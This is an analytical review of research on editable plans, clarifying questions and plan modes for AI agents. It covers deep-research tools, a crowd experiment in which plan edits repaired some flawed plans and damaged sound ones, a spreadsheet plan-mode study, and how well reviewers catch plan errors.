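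Feng, Pu and colleagues also wrote that users of deep-research products could not take part once the research had begun. This is no longer true of ChatGPT, though OpenAI doesn't mention any way to rerun a single step or correct its results, as Nora did. Other prototypes also allow intervention during the work. In *ResearStudio* (2025), users can override or refine any step as it happens. *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) presents a system that helps users clarify the scope beforehand and intervene later.

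### Whether user input improves the report

No study seems to have isolated the effect of editing a research plan. That would require the same agent to produce reports on the same question from edited and unedited plans. Existing studies test other kinds of input or combine plan edits with other features.

The largest study is IDRBench, in which Feng, Huang and colleagues compared reports that an agent wrote alone with reports it wrote when it could question a user. They took 100 research requests, half in Chinese and half in English, each paired with a finished report. A language model shortened the requests by 10% to 90%, and seven models then researched the shortened versions. In the interactive runs, the agent could ask for input once during planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user and based its answers on the paired report, which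 the agent couldn't see.

The researchers scored each new report by how closely it matched the paired one, averaging five measures on a scale of 0 to 100. Interaction raised the score by 6.39 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.09 to 7.82. Across the 700 comparisons, the score rose by more than half a point in 74.4% and fell by more than half a point in 19.9%. Average gains ranged from 3.37 points for GPT-5.1, which had the best score when working alone, to 10.96 for Llama 4 Maverick, which had the worst. All seven models date from 2025, and today's stronger models may well gain less.

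IDRBench's design favours interaction because the researchers removed details from each request and then supplied a simulated user who could restore them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A person who writes a thorough request has less to add. The score also measures similarity to one particular report, which isn't the same as accuracy or usefulness. The confidence interval doesn't cover variation between repeated runs of the same task, so some of the individual rises and falls are probably due to chance.

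In a small check with one model, two people answered the agent's questions on ten tasks in place of the simulated user. Their answers raised the average score from 71.25 to 76.76, compared with 78.42 for the simulated user on the same tasks. But nobody edited a plan in any of these runs. The agent turned the request into a research brief, and the user could influence it only by answering questions.

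Balepur and colleagues gave real users a research assistant, MyScholarQA, that infers a user's interests from papers they choose. When the user asks a question, the assistant proposes a list of actions, such as finding papers on a certain topic or adding a section on metrics. The user can edit each action or switch it off before the assistant writes the report.

In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers approved of 73% of what they judged, which included the inferred interests, the proposed actions and how the report carried them out. Of the actions they disliked, 43.8% were so specific that they would have restricted the report too much, and 23.6% strayed too far from the question. Users can fix both faults by editing or removing the action. But the study didn't include reports with the bad actions left in, so it can't show how much the users' changes helped.

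In an earlier trial, all five participants preferred MyScholarQA's reports to those of the simpler system it is built on. This is the closest available comparison of reports with and without user choices, but the simpler system also lacked the inferred interests. The participants had also put some work into the personalised reports, which may have led them to rate those reports more favourably.

Balepur and colleagues also asked four language models to predict which outputs users would like. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. This is a reason for caution about IDRBench, because language models played the user and produced part of the score.

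Two other papers concern user input before the plan. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) tests a method of clarifying and refining the user's request before a research agent receives it. With this method, OpenAI's deep research and an open-source agent produced reports that were better tailored to the user than with the alternatives. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Qwen DeepResearch produced better reports when it asked better clarifying questions, but a clear request could explain both. Clarifying questions may therefore account for some of the benefit that people attribute to an editable plan.

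### One review before the run, or changes throughout

Feng, Pu and colleagues argue that reviewing a plan once and then leaving the agent to carry it out is too rigid, because early results often show that the plan needs to change. Their lab study doesn't test this claim, because the chat version had no plan to approve beforehand and let people redirect the agent after any answer. They acknowledge that a version with an editable plan but no step-by-step execution would have been a useful comparison.

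Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found similar frustrations among users of other systems. For *InterDeepResearch*, they interviewed eight frequent users of deep-research agents, all of whom wanted to steer the agent while it worked. One described watching it drift from what they had expected with no way to correct it. Another wanted to tell the agent to pursue a promising lead that had turned up along the way. A better plan might have prevented the drift, but it could not have included a lead that nobody had found yet. The interviewers had asked participants to choose a task they would want to take an active part in and to point out when they would intervene, which makes the unanimous answer less surprising.

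Participants in Cocoa's lab study changed their plans both to add preferences they already had and to respond to what the agent found. One reran a search to cover their preferred publication venues, which they could have specified at the start. Another used unexpected search terms from the agent to broaden their idea of the topic.

Only IDRBench directly compares early and late input. Feng, Huang and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks and varied when the agent could ask questions. The scores again measure how closely the reports matched the paired ones.

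| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only, once | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only, up to three times | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing only, once | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| All three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

For both models, asking one round of questions during planning helped more than asking up to three rounds during the research. The planning round alone achieved about 91% of the gain from all three stages with Llama 4 Maverick, but only about 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

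These figures probably understate the value of later input. The simulated user had a fixed report in mind from the start, but a real researcher learns from the results and may come to want something different. Showing a plan also differs from asking questions, because a plan might prompt the user to mention things the agent wouldn't have asked about.

Continuous steering also has drawbacks. Someone who approves each step has to stay at the computer, and changing an early step means running the later ones again. Two participants in Cocoa's lab study preferred to let the whole plan run because they could think about something else in the meantime and still fix problems afterwards.

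Whether reviewing the plan once is enough probably depends on the task. Feng, Pu and colleagues found that people appreciated a full plan for predictable work such as a literature review, while a few preferred to plan one step at a time when brainstorming. Their criticism of reviewing the plan only once is therefore most convincing for open-ended exploration. For a well-defined report, one careful review may be enough. Testing this would require an experiment in which some users can edit the plan only before the run and others can edit it throughout. Graders would then judge the reports without knowing which group produced them.

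## When edits repair a plan and when they damage it

The flight example comes from an experiment that separates plan edits from other kinds of help better than the studies of research assistants do. He and colleagues let some participants edit the agent's plan while others had to accept the same plan unchanged, then checked whether the agent completed the task correctly. Editing fixed one flawed plan, but only for about one editor in nine, and it damaged some sound plans. Across all six tasks, editing made no clear difference to the results.

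### The experiment

He and colleagues recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the results of 248, in four groups of 60 to 64. In one group the agent worked alone, and in the others the user took part in planning, execution or both. Those involved in planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in an editor. Participants in every group said whether they trusted the plan, so even those without the editor had some reason to read it.

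The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Each participant did six tasks in random order using simulated services. The percentages below show how often the agent reached the correct result. Harmless extras, such as an additional flight search, didn't count as errors.

| Task | Fault in the agent's plan | Agent alone | User in execution only | User in planning only | User in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
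| Buy euros and sell dollars | One step holds two actions | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | No step to look up the card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | A final step the agent can't perform | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change Thursday's alarm | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book two flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
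| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The average was highest when users took part in both stages, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Editing had a significant effect on only two tasks, raising success on one and lowering it on the other. On the currency task, about 14 of the 121 people with the editor succeeded, compared with none of the 127 without it. On the alarm task, about 95 of the 121 with the editor succeeded, compared with about 117 of the 127 without it.

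He and colleagues also graded every plan from 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups with editing, a small but significant decline. Editing raised the average grade on the currency task and lowered it on the other five.

### Why editing could repair the currency plan

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and, separately, sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps, logging in to the account and conducting "foreign exchange transactions", and lists both the purchase and the sale under the second. Because the agent turns each main step into one action, it logs in, buys the euros and stops. To repair the plan, the user has to make the sale a separate third step.

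Someone supervising the execution could correct the purchase but couldn't add a step for the sale, so nobody succeeded without the plan editor, even in the group that checked every action.

Most editors still missed the fault, even though they had learned the one-action rule. The average grade for this plan rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4. A complete repair would add three points, so the increase is about what would happen if 10% to 13% of editors fixed the plan and the rest made no difference. The success rates were also 10% and 13%.

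Editors had less to gain from fixing the other two flawed plans. In the credit card task, the user gives only the last five digits of the card, and the plan has no step for finding the full number. He and colleagues write in their appendix that the agent can't complete the task correctly without this step. But in their results, the agent working alone completed it correctly 78% of the time, a discrepancy they don't explain. If the agent could usually manage without the step, adding it would help little.

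The plan for the TV repair ends with a step that sends the user the reservation number. None of the agent's available actions matches this step, and in the appendix example, the agent books the repair twice. The intended fix is to delete the step, but the user asked the agent to "tell me the reservation number," so anyone who compares the plan with the request has good reason to keep it. An editor has to know what the agent can do, as well as what the user wants, to see the fault.

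### How people spoiled sound plans

In the alarm task, the user wants to wake at 7:30 every weekday, then cancel Thursday's alarm and set one for 8:00 that evening instead. The agent's three-step plan does exactly this. Editing lowered the plan's average grade from 5.0 to 4.3 in the group that only edited, and to 4.8 in the group that also supervised the execution.

He and colleagues don't describe the individual edits, but users could plausibly make several mistakes when editing this plan. Its first heading is "Set the alarm for every day", but the details underneath correctly specify Monday to Friday, so an editor might try to fix a fault that isn't there. Someone who assumes the new alarm replaces the old one could delete the cancellation, and Thursday's morning alarm would then still ring. Someone else could mistake 8:00 in the evening for an error and change it to the morning.

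The editor also made mistakes hard to reverse. Deleting a step removed all its sub-steps, and there was no undo function, which some participants asked for. Participants editing plans used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. The intended repairs required only one deletion per person, in the TV plan, or 121 in total, so at least two-thirds of the deletions removed something else. Many of these were probably harmless, because the plans were full of lines such as "Confirm successful login", and one participant complained that they were far too detailed. But the agent took the details for each action from the sub-steps, so a user who tidied up a plan could easily remove a time or an amount that the agent needed.

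When He and colleagues analysed the effect of supervising the execution, they left out every case in which editing had lowered a plan's grade. In the remaining cases, editors' success rates on the alarm task were 94% and 88%, almost the same as without editing. This suggests that bad edits caused the drop in success, rather than a side effect of editing such as tiredness. It doesn't show what careful editing would achieve, because the analysis excluded the edits that made plans worse.

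The published results may slightly understate the damage, because the researchers excluded four participants as outliers for each producing more than three low-quality plans. The agent proposed only one such plan, so all four must have made other plans worse by editing them.

### Trust and effort

He et al. expected editing to make people think critically, as debugging a program does, and so calibrate their trust better. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top grade or distrusted one with a lower grade. Calibrated trust averaged 0.51 when the agent worked alone and 0.50 in each of the other groups, so editing didn't improve it.

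Half of the agent's six plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all six would also score 0.50, and most participants came close to trusting them all. Among people without the editor, only 3% to 21% distrusted any given flawed plan. Across all groups, trust in a plan barely correlated with its quality (0.06). It was more closely related to perceived risk, as people tended to trust plans less when they considered the task riskier (-0.29).

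The measure is questionable. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent working alone usually got the right result with it. It also counts trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the agent alone succeeded only 6% of the time. The score therefore shows whether people recognised a plan that the graders considered complete, not whether they could predict the task's success. A separate score for trust in the outcome after execution ranged from 0.64 to 0.66 and also didn't differ significantly between groups.

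Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Those who took part in both stages spent longer on the study, and the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the estimated 30. Editors were less confident about the plans than people who left everything to the agent. Lower confidence would be useful if it came from noticing real faults, but the trust scores don't show that it did.

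### Sound plans that still failed

The agent sometimes failed even when its plan was top-quality and, by the graders' standard, left an editor nothing to fix. Of 717 cases with such a plan, 235 ended with the wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in 2.6% it chose the wrong kind of action.

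The Japan trip accounts for many of the failures. The agent had to choose among several itineraries and usually picked one that didn't match the request. The plan included a step asking the user to choose, but when the agent worked alone, it made the choice itself. Supervising the execution raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most supervisors still ended up with a wrong result.

Unedited plans for the Japan trip led to about 108 of the 235 failures, while unedited plans for the alarm and flight tasks led to the right result about 93% of the time. The failure rate of roughly one in three therefore depends heavily on the Japan trip task.

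He and colleagues conclude that taking part in execution helps more consistently than taking part in planning. This conclusion also rests largely on the Japan trip. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, supervising the execution lowered the success rate on four of the other five tasks, mostly by small amounts, and the average barely changed.

### A break-even rule

The repair rate needed to offset the damage from editing depends on how many plans are flawed to begin with. The following rule is a simple calculation that doesn't come from any of the studies.

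Suppose that a share f of the agent's plans is flawed. Editing repairs a flawed plan with probability r and damages a sound one with probability b. The success gap g is the success rate with sound plans minus the success rate with flawed ones. Editing then changes the overall success rate by:

change = g[fr − (1 − f)b]

Here fr is the share of all plans that editing repairs, and (1 − f)b is the share that it damages. If g is positive, editing helps only when the first is larger than the second, which means:

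r/b > (1 − f)/f

If half the plans are flawed (f = 0.5), editing helps as long as the rate at which it repairs flawed plans (r) is higher than the rate at which it damages sound ones (b). If only a tenth are flawed (f = 0.1), r has to be more than nine times b, because there are nine sound plans for every flawed one.

Suppose an editor repairs 60% of flawed plans and damages 10% of sound ones. If 50 out of 100 plans are flawed, the editor repairs 30 and damages 5. If only 10 are flawed, the editor repairs 6 and damages 9, so it would be better to leave all the plans alone.

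The rule assumes that a repair helps as much as damage hurts, but in practice the two effects can differ a lot in size. A plan with a small fault may work anyway, as the credit card plan usually did, while deleting one necessary step from a sound plan can make it certain to fail. In the experiment, plans graded 1 or 2 succeeded only 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for grades 3 and 4 and about 67% for grade 5. These figures mix different tasks, but they suggest that repairing a very bad plan helps far more than perfecting a mediocre one.

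The results by task remove the need for this assumption because they show separately how much the editor changed the success rate on flawed plans and on sound ones. The figures below are calculated from the published rates, with each task counting equally. They include people who had the editor but left a plan unchanged.

| Participants compared | Change on the three flawed plans | Change on the three sound plans | Share of flawed plans needed to break even |
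|---|---|---|---|
| Execution left to the agent | -3.3 points | -9.7 points | None, since editing did harm on both |
| User also supervised execution | +8.7 points | -3.0 points | About 26% |
| All participants | +2.6 points | -6.4 points | About 71% |

Editing worked better among people who also supervised the execution. Perhaps watching each step become an action taught them what a plan needed to contain. Their edited alarm plans were also better, and they made those edits before the agent began that task. But most of the underlying differences are small enough to be due to chance, so this is only a hypothesis. Even if these figures are right, this group would still lose about two points overall if only a tenth of the plans were flawed.

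### When a language model makes the edit

Participants in this experiment typed their changes directly into the plan. When a language model redrafts the plan instead, it can fail to make the requested repair or introduce a new fault. He, Kim and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-4o. They broke sound plans in known ways, for example by removing a step, then gave the model a correct instruction for reversing the change.

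One part of the test used plans known to give the right answer to 50 maths problems. When the model redrafted the whole plan, the new version led to the right answer in 84% of cases. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, the rate fell to 54.5%, counting only revisions that fitted back into the plan. The difference was especially large when the repair required a new step, with 86% for whole-plan redrafts and 12.8% for partial ones. Showing the model the full plan while it rewrote the selected part raised the 12.8% to 37.8%, so lack of context was part of the problem.

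Across the full test of 1,150 broken plans, whole-plan redrafts left 97% to 100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the type of repair. Users can therefore probably worry less about unrequested changes than about whether the requested change will work. But every instruction in the test was correct. A real user may misdiagnose the fault or describe the fix badly, which would lower the repair rate further.

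He, Kim and colleagues had 13 staff members at an industrial research lab correct plans that could contain errors. Each worked on eight questions, four with basic editing tools and four with a version that added feedback on selected parts and easier ways to merge or split steps. The added tools reduced effort, but participants produced slightly better plans with the basic ones, so easier editing doesn't necessarily lead to better repairs. Participants checked less carefully as they got tired.

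### How far the results apply

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-group experiment with a newer model or with experts. The study of lab staff is the closest, but every participant could edit the plans, so it can't show whether they would have done better without editing.

Expertise might matter a great deal. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who reported more experience with language models didn't produce better plans or trust them more accurately, but this was self-rated general experience rather than knowledge of the task. A developer editing a plan for their own code knows things about the code that the agent may have missed, while a crowd worker editing a plan to exchange someone else's money has only the request to go on.

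The crowd workers also had little at stake. They earned £8.10 an hour plus £0.05 for every top-quality plan and correct result, and the services were simulated. Someone about to exchange thousands of their own dollars would probably read the plan more closely. He and colleagues chose the tasks partly by perceived risk, but all three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had sound ones, so the experiment can't show whether people edit more carefully when a task seems risky.

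Every task had a fixed right answer, so participants had no preferences of their own to add. Editing could help more on tasks without a right answer. Scoring against fixed answers may even have penalised sensible changes. In the flight task, moving the flights to the day of the meeting would presumably have counted as damaging a sound plan.

Newer models probably propose fewer flawed plans, so by the break-even rule, editing is harder to justify on results alone. The fault in the currency plan might not matter today, because many agents can perform several actions within a step. A better executor could also work around a bad edit, for example by noticing a missing detail and asking for it. Editing might therefore do less good and less harm than it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

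Execution is still a weak point, however. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that matching the executor to the type of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. An editor can do little about such failures, because they arise after the plan is finished.

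He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step while the user edits the plan. In the currency task, this preview would have shown a purchase but no sale. They didn't test it, but they have released the study's code, data and interfaces as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). Other researchers could use these to rerun the experiment on a current model with and without the preview. They could also count how many flawed plans people repaired and how many sound ones they damaged, to estimate r and b directly.

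## Questions asked before the plan, and edits made after it

When people get better results from a plan mode, or like it more, the reason could be the clarifying questions asked before the plan rather than the chance to edit it. In one study, spreadsheet users answered almost every question but seldom changed the plan.

### A plan mode for spreadsheets

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a plan mode they built at Microsoft for an Excel agent. They wanted to know whether planning suits people who make spreadsheets, since they tend to work out what they want as they go.

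In the paper's example, a user named Khushi asks for a household budget. The agent asks about details such as the time period and her sources of income. She answers in the chat, but skips a question about charts because she has no opinion. The agent doesn't repeat skipped questions. If it needs an answer, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan. Claude Code and Cursor, by contrast, require users to answer every question using multiple-choice cards.

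The agent then writes a plan of at most seven steps, with one sentence per step and no technical detail. The plan appears in its own pane, where users can rewrite, add, delete and reorder steps. Khushi removes a category for debt payments and asks in the chat for a chart of her spending. She runs the first four steps, checks the workbook and then runs the rest.

The prototype uses separate agents for planning and execution. The planning agent can read the workbook but has no tools for changing it. When the researchers gave both jobs to a single agent, it sometimes tried to edit the workbook while planning, or change the plan while executing it.

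### What users did with it

Kumar and colleagues tested the prototype with 24 people in February 2026. Each participant did one task with plan mode and a similar one with the ordinary agent, which starts work immediately. Both versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some participants made a personal budget and a personal schedule, while others searched data to choose a holiday and a film. Unlike the tasks in the flight experiment, these had no fixed right answer.

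The researchers counted the requirements that participants expressed, such as an expense category, a chart or a filter on the film data, and noted when each came up.

| Average per task | Ordinary agent | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements the user volunteered | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Requirements in answers to questions | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Requirements added after seeing the plan | No plan shown | 0.7 |
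| Requirements added after seeing changes to the workbook | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Turns in total | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Time taken | 8.8 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Tokens (units of text) the model generated | 17,000 | 11,000 |

Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and their answers contained about six times as many requirements as their reactions to the plan did. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and two edited it in the pane. Six tried running part of the plan.

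These figures suggest that the questions contributed more than the edits, but they don't prove it. Because the questions came first, they could have drawn out requirements that the user would otherwise have mentioned on reading the plan. A plan of seven short sentences also gives people little to correct. And these counts don't show when someone read a plan carefully and agreed with it.

The main effect of plan mode was that people said what they wanted earlier. They expressed about the same number of new requirements with it as without it (6.5 and 6.4), but added more detail to them, mainly when answering questions. This left them with less to refine afterwards, although they spent 1.6 minutes longer on each task.

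Kumar and colleagues attribute the 35% drop in tokens to reduced refinement. Smaller workbooks may also have contributed, since they presumably take fewer tokens to create. The median budget had 4.5 tables with plan mode and 10.5 without.

### Similar workbooks, but a preference for planning

The budgets made with plan mode had fewer tables but only slightly fewer kinds of content, with a median of 9 features compared with 10.5 without it. In the holiday and film tasks, people used a median of 4.5 columns of data with plan mode and 5 without. The researchers compared what the workbooks contained, not how well they worked, so the results would not show whether one version produced more useful budgets.

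Nineteen participants said the spreadsheet they made with plan mode was what they had been aiming for, compared with 20 for the ordinary agent. These ratings don't support Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that planning helped people build spreadsheets closer to their goals, which is based on people refining their spreadsheets less when they used plan mode. Almost everyone was very satisfied with both versions, which left little room for either to do better.

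But when participants compared the two versions directly, they favoured plan mode on nearly every question, including which they enjoyed more and which they could steer better. One exception was that plan mode drew more of their attention to the tool itself. Fourteen participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange the plan, though at least 12 of them had not edited it in the pane.

The preference was strong among people who created a budget and a schedule but weak among those who analysed data. Nine participants who stated many requirements at the start of both tasks enjoyed the ordinary agent more. This makes sense if participants mainly liked being asked questions, because a detailed request leaves less to ask about. People who liked to refine a result as they went were also less keen on planning. One called the ordinary agent "more natural and freestyle."

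Kumar and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Plan mode had unfamiliar buttons and panels, and only its tutorial demonstrated the interface, which may have affected how people judged it. The sample was small, the tasks were short, and almost none of the participants had used an agent in a spreadsheet before. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel Copilot based on this study.

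The tutorial casts the most doubt on participants' praise of editing. The researcher had just told them that they could edit the plan directly, so some may have been repeating what they had heard. The lead author also ran every session and asked participants to explain their questionnaire answers aloud. Participants could probably guess which version was new, and some may have praised it out of politeness.

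### Why people may value control they don't use

Kumar and colleagues argue that editing tools can be valuable even when nobody uses them, because they give people a sense of control. They cite a similar result from Kazemitabaar and colleagues, who found that ways of steering an AI data analysis tool made people feel more in control but didn't improve their performance.

Older evidence suggests that a little control can change how people feel about a machine's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

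In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control was enough. When people couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. People seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by an average of only 1.33 percentiles.

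Being able to adjust the model's forecasts made predictions more accurate in both experiments because more people then chose to use the model, which predicted better than they did. The adjustments themselves were less useful. In the second round of a third experiment, people who adjusted the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.25 percentiles on average, compared with 18.20 for those who used them unchanged and 24.50 for those who used their own judgement. People who could adjust by no more than 10 percentiles did about as well as the unchanged model.

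An editable plan could improve results in the same way, by making people more willing to use an agent for work they would otherwise do worse themselves. The spreadsheet study couldn't detect this benefit because everyone had to use an agent in both tasks.

The third experiment also raises a concern about oversight. In its first round, some participants could adjust the model's forecasts and others had to accept them. Those who could adjust them became more confident in the model relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to use it without any adjustment in the next round, compared with 12% of the others. Having had some control made people more willing to give it up. This was reasonable because the model was better at forecasting than they were, but with an unreliable agent, the same effect could lead people to stop reviewing plans that still need checking.

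Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the people who couldn't adjust the model never saw how badly their own forecasts performed, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison with agents is also loose, because forecasters usually made adjustments, whereas most of the spreadsheet users didn't touch the plan pane. People may like having an edit button they don't use simply because they would want it if the plan were bad.

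### Requirements that nobody has stated

Questions and edits can both bring out what the user knows but hasn't said, but neither helps much when the user doesn't know what the task requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying them would charge customers twice.

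The researchers built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The opening request never covered more than two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. A language model played the owner, who knew only part of what the task required and answered questions based on that partial knowledge.

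The researchers also tested a plan mode with three models. In the first phase, the agent could read files, run experiments and ask the owner questions, but it couldn't edit or submit anything. It then wrote a plan and carried it out. Nobody reviewed the plan, so the test shows the effect of a planning phase without human review. The table gives results for the agent's first submission, with task counts calculated from the published percentages. The score is the average share of requirements met.

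| Model | Score without planning | Score with planning | Tasks fully solved without planning | Tasks fully solved with planning | Tasks fully solved when the request stated everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 45.9% | 2 of 64 | 2 of 64 | 39 of 64 |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 14 of 64 | 11 of 64 | 48 of 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 55.0% | 16 of 64 | 14 of 64 | 52 of 64 |

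Planning never increased the number of tasks solved, and it reduced that number for two models. Differences of two or three tasks could easily be chance. The fall in DeepSeek's score is more convincing, because its score had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points across three repeated runs without planning. GPT-5.6-Luna's improvement almost disappears when compared with its 44.7% average over repeated runs without planning. The researchers didn't repeat the runs with planning.

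According to Liu and colleagues, agents often stopped investigating too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then carried it out. The instructions may have made this worse. In ordinary runs, the agent worked throughout under a warning that the owner might be wrong or have an incomplete picture. In the execution phase of plan mode, its instructions were only to make the edits in the plan, check them as the plan described and submit the work. A plan mode that encouraged the agent to keep looking for missing requirements might have worked better.

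A human reviewer might not have helped. The shop owner believes that retrying payments is the solution, so a plan to do that would look right. The owner could notice the problem only if the agent had checked the payment records first and reported in the plan that most timed-out customers had already paid. Reviewing that plan would be useful even if the owner made no edits, because it would correct the owner's understanding of the problem.

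Real projects seem to contain both kinds of missing requirement. Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. The first request left out something important in 56% of them. Of the useful requirements these users added later, 52% could have been inferred from earlier evidence. But this evidence included errors and results that appeared during the work, so an agent couldn't have found all of it while planning. The remaining 48% presumably had to come from the user.

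Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) also found in *SWE-RPG* that missing requirements were a major cause of failure. They tested three coding agents with six models on 163 changes to existing software, and compared each failed attempt with a reference list of requirements and a reference plan. The agents completed only 31.5% of the tasks on average. The most common problem was failing to infer an implicit requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the setup. In one task, the user reported that importing a certain type of file removed spaces it should have kept. The request didn't mention that the fix had to leave the handling of a similar file type unchanged. An agent could have learned this by asking one question, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would have asked or whether a user would have spotted the problem in a plan.

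The following table is an inference from these studies about what could reveal each kind of requirement before the work is finished.

| Source of the requirement | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows it but hasn't said it | The household has no debts | A question, or reading the plan |
| The project's records show it, but the user doesn't know it | Timed-out payments usually went through | An investigation by the agent, with the findings in the plan |
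| The user discovers it from the result | The finished budget is too complicated to keep up to date | Running part of the plan and looking at the output |

### How to separate questions from edits

Experiments that vary questions and plan edits independently are hard to find. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of research on adapting agents to their users, treats the two as different ways to improve a plan. It notes that too many questions burden the user, while an agent that commits to a plan too soon may misread what the user wants.

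Existing studies test either questions before the plan or edits after it, but not both. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent must finish questioning a simulated client, who knows all the requirements, before it starts building. The test scores separately how well the agent understood the requirements and whether its software works. This distinguishes misunderstandings from bad programming, but the client has no plan to edit. He, Kim and colleagues compared tools for editing a plan, but did not include a version in which the agent asked questions. IDRBench, the test of research agents, varied when the agent could ask questions but never let the user change a plan.

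A direct test would need four groups: one with questions, one with an editable plan, one with both and one with neither. Suppose graders scored the finished work out of 100 and gave the invented averages below.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| No plan to edit | 50 | 65 |
| Editable plan | 60 | 67 |

The full plan mode gains 17 points over the ordinary agent. Editing adds 10 points by itself but only 2 after the questions, because the two features mostly recover the same missing information. Comparing only the full mode with the ordinary agent could therefore lead someone to give the editor too much credit. The developer of this tool could drop the editor with little effect on the results, though users might lose some oversight.

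The agent should write a plan in every group, even if the user never sees it, because planning can change how an agent works even when nobody reviews the plan. All participants should get equally thorough tutorials. Two more groups could see the plan but not edit it, which would show whether reading it is enough to make people feel in control. The researchers could also ask these users to predict what the agent will do, which would measure oversight separately from the quality of the work.

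The tasks need requirements that the researchers know but participants might leave out of their requests. Each participant could receive a description of a family with irregular income and no debts, then write their own request for a budget. Graders could then check each workbook against the description without knowing which version produced it. Some requirements should appear only in the project's files, to test whether the agent finds them itself. Tasks about assigned families wouldn't reflect participants' own tastes, so participants should also do a task for themselves and later rate the results without being told which version produced them.

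The study would need to be much larger than the existing ones. In the invented example, the benefit of editing is 8 points smaller when questions come first. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 780 people across the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could need fewer people if each person tried several versions.

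Now that Excel Copilot has a plan mode, Microsoft could run a cheaper version of the experiment by randomly turning off the questions for some users and the plan editor for others, then comparing how often people correct or discard the finished work. This would show which feature saves people from redoing work, but not whether they overlooked mistakes in the workbooks they kept.

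## Whether reviewers notice errors in a plan

Users can correct only the errors they notice, and most people in the flight experiment trusted even the flawed plans. Later studies have looked at whether prompts, explanations or expertise help people notice errors, with mixed results.

### Four kinds of plan error

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) sorted plan errors into four kinds for an experiment on AI-assisted writing. The examples below come from that experiment, except the misordered one, which is invented because none of their plans had steps in the wrong order.

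| Error | Example | How a reader could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | A plan to summarise a council meeting for the mayor leaves out follow-up actions, which the request mentions | Compare the plan with the request |
| Wrong step | A plan to report on reviews of an app emphasises the positives, though many reviews are complaints | Compare the step with the reviews |
| Superfluous step | A plan for a short summary of new findings about Anne Frank's death adds the symbolic importance of her diary | Ask what the step contributes |
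| Misordered steps | A plan books a hotel before checking the dates of the conference | Work through the plan in order |

Reviewers who read the whole plan will at least see any wrong or unnecessary step. To notice a missing step, they have to work out what the plan should contain and then look for each item, which takes more effort the longer the plan is.

The council plan's six steps cover the agenda item, its background, the people involved, the councillors' arguments, the vote and the closing thanks, but they omit the follow-up actions mentioned in the request. The plan looks like a complete summary to anyone who doesn't check it against the request. If the request hadn't mentioned follow-up actions, the reader would have had to know from experience that a mayor needs them.

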